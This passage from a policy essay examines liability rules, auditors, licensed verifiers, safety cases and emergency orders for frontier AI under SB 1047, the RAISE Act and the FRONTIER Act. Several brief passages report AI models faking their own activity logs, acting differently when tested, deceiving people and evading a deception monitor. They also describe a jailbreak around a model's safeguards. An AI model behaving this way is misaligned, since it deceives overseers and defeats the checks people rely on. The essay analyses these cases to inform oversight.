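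The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. Article 2(9) defined a duty of care as a required standard of conduct for avoiding damage to legally protected interests. Article 3 would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, and Article 4 would have let them presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. As Kierans and colleagues note, the EU abandoned the proposal in early 2025. A business with wrecked equipment must therefore rely on the ordinary law of its own country.

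Ramakrishnan proposes a similar presumption for American negligence law. If a model has clearly malfunctioned, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove it was careful. The first version eases the victim's burden of production and the second shifts the burden of persuasion, which is also how Thayer's and Morgan's views of presumptions differ.

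### The care standard California rejected

Lawmakers can also write a duty of care specifically for frontier AI. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing or materially enabling "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would also have prohibited a developer from releasing a model, or using it for most internal purposes, if there was an unreasonable risk of such harm.

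The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* noted that the state's Civil Code already imposed a general duty of ordinary care. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore described the bill as either creating new duties or spelling out existing ones. The bill would have added enforcement by the attorney general, who could have sought an injunction as well as damages without waiting for a catastrophe. The attorney general would have had the burden of proving that a risk was unreasonable or that a developer had not taken reasonable care.

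Some of the bill's provisions dealt with weaknesses of ordinary lawsuits. A court judging a developer's care would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, whether it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. No single factor would have been conclusive. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to ensure that investigators could trace a model's actions back to it, which would have helped victims prove causation. If a company had arranged its subsidiaries to avoid liability, the court could have made the whole group pay.

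Supporters thought the bill's requirements were modest. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and dozens of current and former employees of AI companies said in a letter that it was "feasible and appropriate" for developers to test for severe harms and adopt reasonable safeguards (Michigan Public, 2024). Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told KQED that people were already trying to shut down power grids and build chemical weapons, and that the question was whether AI would make it easier. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who runs an AI start-up, opposed the bill, arguing that it would harm American innovation (Fortune, 2024).

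Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller ones proved just as dangerous. He also criticized it for applying stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used the system in a risky setting.

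The legislature could have met Newsom's first objection by choosing a different threshold. His second is weaker against a duty of reasonable care, since a court would expect few precautions for a harmless use. It is stronger against the bill's fixed duties, such as yearly audits, which would have applied to every covered developer. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. SB 53, which he signed a year later, relies on published frameworks and incident reports, and mentions due care only in its findings.

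### New York's short-lived release bar

New York went a step further when its governor signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, which barred large developers from releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or certain criminal acts by an AI model. The bill's sponsor, Gounardes (2025), compared the required safeguards to seat belts and airbags.

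The prohibition was narrower than it looked, because harm done by a person using the model counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm, and the person's conduct was foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities. An attack with a 2 percent chance is foreseeable, but few people would call it probable. A developer could therefore have argued that the most worrying kind of misuse was not covered.

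The governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original text was to take effect 90 days after it became law, so the release bar was nominally in force for about a week. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendment removed the bar.

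The replacement text from the New York State Senate (2026) mentions due care only in its opening statement of legislative intent, which imposes no duty on anyone. The attorney general can penalise a large developer for failing to publish or follow its own framework, but not just for releasing a model that was too dangerous. The act preserves duties under other laws, so a victim can still sue for negligence. Under the original act, the state could have gone to court before anyone was hurt, so the amendment moved that part of the risk from developers to the public.

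### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have also proposed liability rules. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would create a federal right to sue AI developers based on product liability principles. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article still lists it as a proposal, and it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

Ball's (2025) model statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, takes a lighter approach. It describes duties of reasonable care as better suited to fast-changing technology than licences or fixed rules. Courts would consider how the developer had distributed the model and who controlled it when the harm occurred. Section 4 expressly leaves existing burdens of proof unchanged, so breach and causation would be as hard for victims to prove as they are now.

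### Harms larger than the company

All of these rules are much weaker when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Any compensation award would bankrupt the company, which is the problem Shavell identified.

Weil proposes charging developers for catastrophic risks when a smaller accident reveals them. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, so ordinary compensation totals $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each victim would therefore receive a further $20 million in punitive damages.

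Current law is an obstacle to Weil's proposal because punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to award many times the actual loss. In his example, the punitive damages are 200 times the actual loss. He thinks state courts could change these doctrines, but he prefers legislation because companies need to know the rule before they act.

The calculation also depends on how often near misses happen. Weil's $2 billion award makes the developer bear the full risk only if systems like this one almost always cause a smaller accident that victims can prove. If only one in ten did, the expected award would be $200 million for a $2 billion risk. A court could compensate by multiplying the award by ten, but $20 billion might bankrupt the developer again. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a discussion on LessWrong, Weil conceded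 that his scheme would not sufficiently deter disasters that are unlikely to follow such accidents.

The Hugging Face breach looks like the sort of near miss Weil had in mind. To set punitive damages for it, a jury would have to estimate the chance that similar models would have caused a catastrophe in less fortunate circumstances. Weil admits that such estimates are very hard to make, but argues that every policy on AI risk depends on them, at least implicitly. Unlike a regulator deciding before release, a jury would at least know how the system had failed.

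Compulsory insurance could constrain a developer before any accident. Weil suggests that the required cover should increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not persuade an insurer to cover it, or investors to put up enough capital, could not deploy the model. This is close to requiring the developer to prove safety, but to an insurer instead of a regulator. The insurer would have good reason to examine the evidence carefully because its own money would be at stake.

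In the hypothetical release, full insurance cover of $20 billion would cost at least $400 million for an untested model and about $90 million for one that had passed the test. The developer would not release the model untested. But testing and then insuring it would cost about $100 million on average, slightly more than the $98 million the developer expects to lose by abandoning the model, so it would withhold a model that is worth testing and releasing.

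| Expected cost, $ million | Developer's choice | Developer | Users | Victims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, victims can always prove their case | Test, release after a pass | 20 | 29 | 80 | 129 |
| Negligence, victims can prove it 40% of the time | Release untested | 16 | 0 | 384 | 400 |
| Strict liability, developer can pay $2 billion | Test, release after a pass | 28 | 29 | 72 | 129 |
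| Strict liability with full insurance | Withhold | 98 | 294 | 0 | 392 |

Weil's subsidies would solve the problem here cheaply. A $2 million grant towards the test would change the developer's decision and lower the total expected loss from $392 million to $129 million. Ramakrishnan warns, however, that a general-purpose model can be misused in so many ways that its risks are difficult to insure. If nobody will write the policy, the insurance requirement would effectively ban every developer except those rich enough to cover themselves.

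The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with a similar problem in American nuclear power by requiring operators to carry insurance and capping their liability at the amount available. The public was left to bear any larger loss. Kierans and colleagues think a cap could persuade AI developers to accept strict safety standards in exchange. Weil rejects the comparison because engineers know how to make a reactor safe, while nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe. A cap would weaken the developer's incentive to prevent the largest disasters. The EU's directive leaves the matter to national governments, which may set up funds for victims when the liable company is insolvent.

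Liability can also discourage developers from investigating the risks of their own models, even though society depends on them to do so. A memo warning of a possible catastrophe may save lives, but a victim's lawyer could also use it against the developer. Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence as the best basis for lawsuits over AI, thinks this problem makes relying on lawsuits alone inadequate and in some respects "perverse". SB 1047 would have reduced the problem by counting a rigorous investigation in the developer's favour. Ramakrishnan proposes giving government bodies or neutral experts the power to ensure that developers investigate properly before anyone is harmed.

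## Who judges the evidence, and whether it can carry the burden

Ramakrishnan's proposal needs someone to decide whether a developer has investigated its model properly. Every rule that requires a developer to show something needs someone to judge whether it has done so, because the burden has little effect otherwise. The judge could be the developer itself, an auditor it pays, a private verifier that the state licenses, or a state agency.

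| Judge | What it can see | What it loses by a wrongful release | What it loses by a wrongful restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything | Damages, up to its assets | Revenue from the model |
| Auditor the developer pays | What the developer agrees to show | Reputation, perhaps a lawsuit | The client |
| Licensed verifier | What the law entitles it to see | Its licence | The client, if developers choose their verifiers |
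| State agency | What the law entitles it to see | Public trust | Very little |

The developer knows most about the model but, like the invented developer, may release it when society would do better to wait. An agency is more likely to make the opposite mistake and wait too long. An outside firm could avoid both biases, but it may become reluctant to find fault if it depends on the developer's money.

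### Auditors that the developer pays

Illinois's SB 315 relies on such firms. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) explains that the developer pays its own auditor, who must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have "demonstrated competence". The law does not expressly empower any agency to write more detailed rules, and few auditing standards for frontier AI are generally accepted yet. According to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that outside assessments "remain limited and non-standardised".

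Bullock, who works at LawAI, expects these auditors to compete on leniency. A developer will prefer the firm that causes it the least trouble, and its only reason to hire a stricter one is that it might later be sued. An auditor that earns $5 million a year from a client and hopes to keep that client for ten years risks $45 million in future fees if its first report is harsh. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors follow detailed standards and can lose their licences. Bullock thinks the Illinois provisions are well designed and blames the problem on the state's limited capacity to run a complicated technical programme.

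The White House accord of September 2026 asks for even less. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes it as voluntary but "morally binding", with four layers: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms for companies as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and policing themselves.

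On 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The dated commitments also don't set a standard for the auditors to apply or require the companies to act on the findings. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring the most lenient auditor it can find.

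Some developers want a stronger rule. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act's independent audit requirement, the first time it had endorsed a federal audit mandate. A company that intends to pay for careful audits has a commercial reason to want its competitors to pay for them too.

### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

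Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would hire an auditor each year to check whether it had substantially complied with its own safety framework. This resembles the Illinois audit, though the bill bars either company from having a financial interest in the other and bans fees that depend on the result. Those rules would prevent the crudest kind of influence, but an auditor could still lose next year's contract over an unfavorable finding.

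A very large developer would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, which would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards are good enough. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, compares the auditor's job to checking that a student's essay addresses the question, and the verifier's to judging whether its arguments are sound.

Section 5 of the bill, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require every verifier to have a licence from the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. An applicant would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry, disclose its funding and submit a plan covering its methods, staff and procedure for correcting problems. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate, so the applicant would carry the burden of proof.

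The verifier also carries the burden when it defends its licence. If a model it has verified turns out to fall short of the bill's standard, the Under Secretary must revoke the licence unless the verifier demonstrates that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer failed to carry it out. This gives verifiers a strong reason to look hard for problems. It may also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness, so that they can point to the right one afterwards. Officials may struggle to pick out the serious findings from such a list.

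Verifiers will find it difficult to stay independent, because only very large developers would need them and each verifier would have very few possible clients. The developer also chooses its verifier and presumably pays it. The bill's main safeguard is the Under Secretary's power to order another assessment at any time, for instance to see whether someone else reproduces the findings. Suppose leniency keeps a client worth $5 million a year, and losing the licence would cost the verifier $50 million. Leniency would become unprofitable once the chance of getting caught exceeded 10 percent a year. The office might not be able to check often enough to achieve that, since *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* doubted that the office would have the resources for its many duties.

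The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and its work would cover models the developer uses only internally. It would have to describe in its report any material limits on what it saw. The bill sets these deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Verifier reports to the developer and the Under Secretary | At least every six months |
| Developer describes its response to the recommendations | 14 days after receiving the report |
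| Verifier gives its opinion of the response | 7 days after that |
| Developer sends the Under Secretary a summary and the opinion | 30 days after receiving the report |
| Developer publishes a redacted copy of the report | 30 days after receiving the report |
| Verifier reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds | 7 days after reaching that conclusion |
| Verifier refers an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce | 72 hours after finding it, or sooner if practicable |

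The report goes to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate over the finished text before officials see it. After a referral, the Secretary considers whether to issue an emergency order. Otherwise the developer can release a model without waiting for the verifier's approval.

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. The bill requires developers and verifiers to keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years, but a verifier that arrives months after an incident still depends on what the developer recorded. In the Hugging Face breach, the models had faked parts of their own activity logs.

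### Benefits that outweigh catastrophic risk

The verifier would judge whether safeguards are "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits of a frontier model" in interstate or foreign commerce "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", taking account of the probability and size of both. This standard is essentially the break-even rule. The invented model would narrowly fail it before testing, with expected benefits of $392 million against expected harm of $400 million. After passing the $10 million test, the model would easily meet the standard, with expected benefits of $398 million against expected harm of about $90 million.

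The bill counts every anticipated benefit, but it counts harm only from single incidents large enough to be catastrophic. A model that enabled thousands of small frauds could cause greater total losses than one such incident without affecting the result.

The test also compares totals, so a developer can pass it without adding a cheap safeguard. A model with $1 billion in expected benefits and $400 million in expected catastrophic harm would pass, even if a $20 million safeguard could prevent 90% of that harm. Under Learned Hand's formula, leaving out that safeguard would be negligent. Congress could fix this by also requiring any safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents.

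The bill sets no standard of proof for the comparison. The words "adequate to ensure" suggest that a bare majority of the evidence is not enough, but two honest verifiers could still disagree about how sure they need to be. The developer also has the best information about its model's future benefits and a reason to exaggerate them.

### Whether the developer must act on the findings

The June draft of the Great American AI Act let officials punish a developer that failed to hire a verifier or give it timely access to records. Bullock complained that a developer that met both requirements might not have to act meaningfully on the verifier's recommendations. He wanted the statute to include a clear enforcement power, because courts have become sceptical of agencies that interpret broad grants of authority generously.

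The July bill only partly addresses his point. The developer must describe what it has done or intends to do about each report, and it faces penalties of up to $1 million a day if it does not reply or misleads the Under Secretary. But section 5 does not expressly require it to carry out the recommendations. The Under Secretary can write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but that power appears among the provisions on licensing verifiers, and the list of penalized violations does not mention those rules. A developer could argue in court that it had complied by explaining why it would do nothing. King reports that Bullock nevertheless called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

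Ignoring a verifier's recommendation would still be risky for a developer. If the model later hurt someone, the recommendation would be powerful evidence that the developer had been careless, and a redacted copy would already be public. The threat of liability is weakest for the largest disasters, because a developer could not pay for the damage. A better rule would make the verifier's finding a rebuttable presumption. The developer would have to carry out each recommendation by a deadline unless it showed the Under Secretary that another measure would work as well.

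Victims could rarely sue the verifier. The bill makes it immune from claims over catastrophic harm, even if it was careless, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The victim must prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that acted consistently with its duties and the Under Secretary's guidance has not committed it as a matter of law. The victim also cannot demand the verifier's files until the court has dealt with any motion to dismiss, though those files may hold the only proof.

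Immunity probably makes little difference to the compensation that victims of a major disaster receive, because a small firm could never pay for the damage. Without immunity, some competent firms might also refuse the work. But immunity removes one reason for firms to be careful, so nearly all of their incentive has to come from the threat of losing their licence.

### The case for private verifiers

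King's main argument for private verifiers is that a statute can set the goal and let them improve the methods, so Congress does not have to write today's tests into law. Private firms could also recruit former AI company engineers, people from insurance, and experts from the world's AI safety institutes. The idea of private verifiers comes from a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which licensed private regulators would compete to meet goals the government sets.

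King predicts that no developer will want a verifier known for being slow, incompetent or more expensive than its rivals. But a careful verifier may well be slower and more expensive than a careless one. Fathom, an advocacy group, wants competing verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill would hold them accountable almost entirely through their licences, so their accountability would depend on how closely the government watches them.

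The Under Secretary could instead assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers. Verifiers would then have no reason to please the companies they assess, but also less reason to work quickly. Either way, the government would need its own experts. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The July bill gives the centre no formal role, but King still wants Congress to invest heavily in it. Bullock adds that the government cannot build this expertise within months of discovering a need for it.

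Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 315 among the laws that the bill's pre-emption clause targets, so the federal audit rules would probably replace the Illinois ones.

### Safety cases

Any judge needs evidence in a form it can check. One such form is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer states an overall claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. The developer has the burdens of production and persuasion, but the judge can see which step is weakest and ask for more evidence there.

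The company with the inconclusive biology tests might claim that offering its model through its own website will not materially raise the chance of a biological attack in the next year. It could argue that the model cannot give a novice much help, and that its safeguards would block any help it could give. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the model can help and a 5 percent chance that the safeguards would fail. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.5 percent, which is below the invented release's break-even of 1.96 percent. If the safeguards fail only on models that can help, the chance is 5 percent, which is above it. The decision therefore depends on whether the two are connected. They might be, because a model that hides its abilities from testers may also evade the safeguards.

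A safety case also depends on the model's stated use. If the company later published the model's weights, anyone could remove the safeguards, and the company would need a new safety case. A safety case can also look complete even though one of its steps rests on a kind of evidence that could never support that step.

### What behavioural tests cannot show

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that AI laws increasingly depend on steps of this kind. Regulators want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, shows no early signs of escaping control, and lacks catastrophic capabilities. Most of the available evidence comes from behavioural tests, in which people give the model inputs and examine its outputs. A model that hides an objective during testing can produce the same outputs as a model without one, so a clean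 result doesn't show that a model has no hidden objective.

Behavioural tests do support other claims, such as that a model has a capability, or that its bias or error rate is below a certain level. If a model refuses all of 300 randomly chosen dangerous requests, testers can be 95 percent confident that it would comply with fewer than about 1 percent of requests of the same kind. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million consecutive refusals, and the result would still cover only the kinds of request the testers had thought of.

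Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, voluntary frameworks and other instruments, comparing how much access to a model each one's evidence assumes with how much outside verifiers actually get. California's SB 53 fell into their worst category, because checking its claims about catastrophic capability would require more access than verifiers routinely have. Seth and Sankarapu read the primary text of only four of the 21 instruments and acknowledge that the grading involved judgement. The FRONTIER Act came later, and its right of access to systems and "all other information reasonably necessary" might let a verifier examine a model's internal workings.

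Researchers have made some progress with such examinations. A linear probe is a simple statistical tool that looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Even at those rates, if only one answer in a thousand were deceptive, about nine flags in ten would be false alarms.

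They propose a voluntary trial that would combine probes with two other methods: disabling parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changes, and comparing the model before and after its safety training. An outside verifier would repeat the analysis on secure hardware and publish the result even if it failed. They think that probes and smaller tests of this kind are feasible now on models with up to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set is not yet practical at frontier scale. They concede that a probe could give a reproducible result while detecting the wrong thing. If the trial fails, they want regulators to ask developers to prove less.

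Concealment is a practical concern. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, quoted by Vishwarupe and colleagues, found that models now "distinguish between evaluation and deployment contexts and alter their behaviour accordingly".

### Making only safe developers apply

A regulator could avoid some of this difficulty if developers with bad models chose to stay out of the market. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem about when a regulator that sees only a model's outputs can achieve this. The regulator charges a fee to enter the market and offers licences whose value depends on the model's test results, and each developer decides whether to pay. A perfect scheme attracts every developer whose model meets the requirement and no others.

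Suppose a licence is worth $100 million to a provider whose model passes the hypothetical test. A safe model passes 90 percent of the time, so its provider expects to earn $90 million. A dangerous model passes 20 percent of the time, so its provider expects $20 million. If the fee to take the test is between those amounts, it deters the dangerous model's provider from applying but not the safe model's. The fee shifts the burden of proof to the provider, which has to stake its own money on passing.

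The theorem identifies the requirements for which a perfect scheme exists, given these conditions:

- Any random mix of failing models must also fail, and so must any borderline case that failing models can approach as closely as they like.
- Providers must know how their own models perform and stay out when they expect to lose money.
- There must be an entry fee, and a cap on what a licence can earn that is higher than the fee.

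The condition about mixtures rules out many ordinary checklists. Suppose a model may comply with at most 10 percent of dangerous biology requests and at most 10 percent of dangerous hacking requests. One model complies with 15 percent of the biology requests and 1 percent of the hacking requests, and another does the reverse. Both fail, but a provider that sends each request to one of the two at random complies with 8 percent of the requests in each subject and passes. An attacker could repeat a biology question until it reached the model that is weaker on biology.

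The regulator can fail every such mixture, but it will then exclude some models that meet both limits. It can instead limit the average of the two rates, but either model would then pass alone, with an average of 8 percent. Singh and colleagues show that a regulator can't avoid this choice if its requirement breaks the condition. The FRONTIER Act's comparison of expected benefits and harms would satisfy the condition if test results revealed both, but a catastrophe is very unlikely to appear in a sample of test results.

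The condition about providers' knowledge is harder to satisfy for frontier AI. The invented developer knows only that its model has a 2 percent chance of being dangerous. It therefore expects to pass about 89 percent of the time and would pay a $50 million fee whether or not the model was dangerous. The theorem also defines compliance by the outputs the regulator can observe, so a model that behaves well only during testing counts as compliant. Singh and colleagues tried their schemes on simulations and a small image classifier, and the schemes worked much as the theorem predicted. Those experiments provide little evidence about models that can recognise a test.

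### Deciding with partial evidence

Defenders of behavioural testing reply that regulators can act on probabilities, as they do with aircraft and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how these fail much better than how AI models fail. But a test that is far too weak to prove a model safe can still improve the decision about whether to release it.

Suppose half of the dangerous models that the invented test would have caught recognise the test and behave well during it. The test then catches 40 percent of dangerous models instead of 80 percent. A model that passes has a 1.3 percent chance of being dangerous, and a flagged model has a 7.5 percent chance. The first is still below the break-even of 1.96 percent and the second is still above it, so the regulator should respond to each result as before. The total expected cost rises from $129 million to about $289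 million, which is still about $100 million less than the cost of the best decision without a test. The test would be worth its price as long as it caught more than about 14 percent of dangerous models.

The damage comes from trusting the test too much. If a dangerous model would do $50 billion of harm, the break-even probability of danger falls to about 0.8 percent. An official who thought the test still caught 80 percent of dangerous models would estimate the probability of danger after a pass at 0.45 percent and release the model. The true probability would be 1.3 percent, high enough to justify holding the model back. Seth and Sankarapu therefore want laws to limit the weight given to behavioural evidence, but do not want regulators to abandon it.

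Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest a similar limit for scientific papers. A claim that a model is below a danger threshold would need evidence that others can check, in confidence if publishing it would be dangerous. Authors who cannot share the evidence even in confidence could describe their experience but not use it to justify a release. A verifier could apply the same rule to a developer, which would then have little to gain by withholding its test data.

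A drafter can also change what the developer has to show. Nobody can yet prove that a model has no hidden objectives, but a developer can test whether its monitoring would catch a model that tried to deceive it. OpenAI ran this test with Astra, and its monitor missed most of the attempts at deception. A verifier could reject a safety case that relied on that monitor, even without knowing Astra's real objectives.

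## What the government must show to stop a model

A verifier that finds an imminent danger can report it but cannot switch the model off. An official or a judge has to decide whether to do that, perhaps while millions of people are using the model and before anyone can be sure the danger is real.

The US government stopped two models in June 2026, using powers Congress had granted for other purposes. Lawmakers have since received two proposals for other ways to stop models. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce halt a model and justify the decision afterwards, while a draft bill from Anthropic would make the Commerce Department persuade a court first.

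### The June export controls

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter placing export restrictions on its newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Anthropic had shared it only with selected partners. Anthropic had released Fable, a version of Mythos with more safeguards, to the public. Frazier (2026) explained in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* that the letter barred foreign nationals from using either model, in theory including those who worked at Anthropic.

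Anthropic cut off everyone, including Americans, to be sure of complying. Bullock thought the order effectively required the company to withdraw Fable from the public. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised other developers to consider whether they now needed controls to check their users' nationality.

The government gave no public explanation for the directive. According to a statement by Anthropic in MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the directive came after officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Frazier described the problem as a potential "narrow" jailbreak that let users get information about security flaws in websites. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said such information would be far more valuable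 to defenders than to attackers. Frazier also cited a post in which David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, attributed the directive to the models' advanced cyber abilities.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic brought Fable back gradually. The government cleared Mythos for American organisations, and Anthropic said it would work with officials to restore access for its other partners. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, noted that the department had never explained the controls. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic fixed a serious flaw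 or officials decided that the flaw had never been serious.

The best defence of the order starts from Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos to the public because it thought the model's abilities too dangerous. If Fable's extra safeguards were all that separated the two models, a reliable way round them would give anyone those abilities. An official who learned of such a method could reasonably act before a hearing. But the argument depends on how much the Amazon researchers' method unlocked, and the published accounts suggest it was limited.

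Bullock wrote that whether the order was wise depended on whom one believed about the vulnerability, but he objected to the process either way. He argued that the government, apparently caught by surprise, had improvised a de facto licensing regime without giving the company due process. In his view, the powers it used were poorly suited to frontier AI and perhaps legally questionable.

Frazier judged the order by four requirements of the rule of law and thought it did badly on all four. The public learned of the decision from Anthropic instead of the government. Developers had no warning that officials might use export controls this way. The legal basis was doubtful, because the export rules deal with discrete transfers of fixed information between known parties, while a model produces new answers for users who may be anonymous. And if advanced cyber abilities justified the order, the government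 should have restricted other companies' comparable models too. A second commentary from the same libertarian think tank, the Cato Institute, treated the order as a threat to free speech because one official could "silence entire models".

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The June order came close to requiring proof of safety. Once the restrictions were in force, Anthropic had to satisfy officials who had announced no standard of proof and no deadline for deciding.

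### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the bill in the U.S. House would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the bill lists, such as the model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

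The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this doesn't require the catastrophe itself to be imminent, because a model with a material chance of causing a disaster next year already presents that risk today. This reading would suit the invented release, where stopping the model is worthwhile even at a low probability of danger. But a judge might think Congress meant "imminent" to require more, and the bill doesn't specify how likely a disaster must be before the risk is material.

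The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which requires only a "preliminary determination" that the risk exists. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but may skip this step, giving written reasons, if the danger is too close to wait. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.

| Days after the provisional order | What happens |
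|---|---|
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, if it has not already ended |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and "bear the burden of demonstrating that adequate evidence supports the order". The government carries the burden of persuasion, even though the model stays off the market in the meantime. The bill doesn't define adequate evidence. Federal purchasing rules use the same phrase for suspending a contractor suspected of misconduct, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. If courts borrowed that meaning, the Secretary would need only a reasonable belief that a material risk exists, which is much less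 than showing that the model is probably dangerous.

The hearing's independence is limited because the Secretary decides whether the Secretary's own evidence is adequate. The bill allows a hearing officer to conduct the hearing, but the Secretary chooses the officer.

A final order lasts 90 days and requires a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at the time of renewal. The developer can also ask the Secretary to lift an order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

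These deadlines put the risk of official delay on the public. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force, and can't issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts have materially changed. If the department hasn't decided a hearing by day 45, the developer may switch the model back on. The original American chemicals law had the same weakness, since a company could start production if the agency ran out of time. The Secretary may have only five days between deciding a hearing and losing the power to issue a final order, which is little time for a new office handling its first emergency.

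Courts have a small role. No court may review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, with a narrow exception for constitutional claims. The developer can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must move as fast as possible. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it, and the court can do so only if the order is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful. Judges commonly apply this test to agency decisions. They ask whether the official considered the relevant evidence and gave a rational explanation, even if they would have decided differently. If competent scientists disagreed about whether a model could help someone make a weapon, the court would probably uphold a carefully explained order that relied on the more worried scientists.

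Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models that the developer trains substantially on its outputs, so a company couldn't avoid the order by renaming or retraining the model.

### The clause against another June

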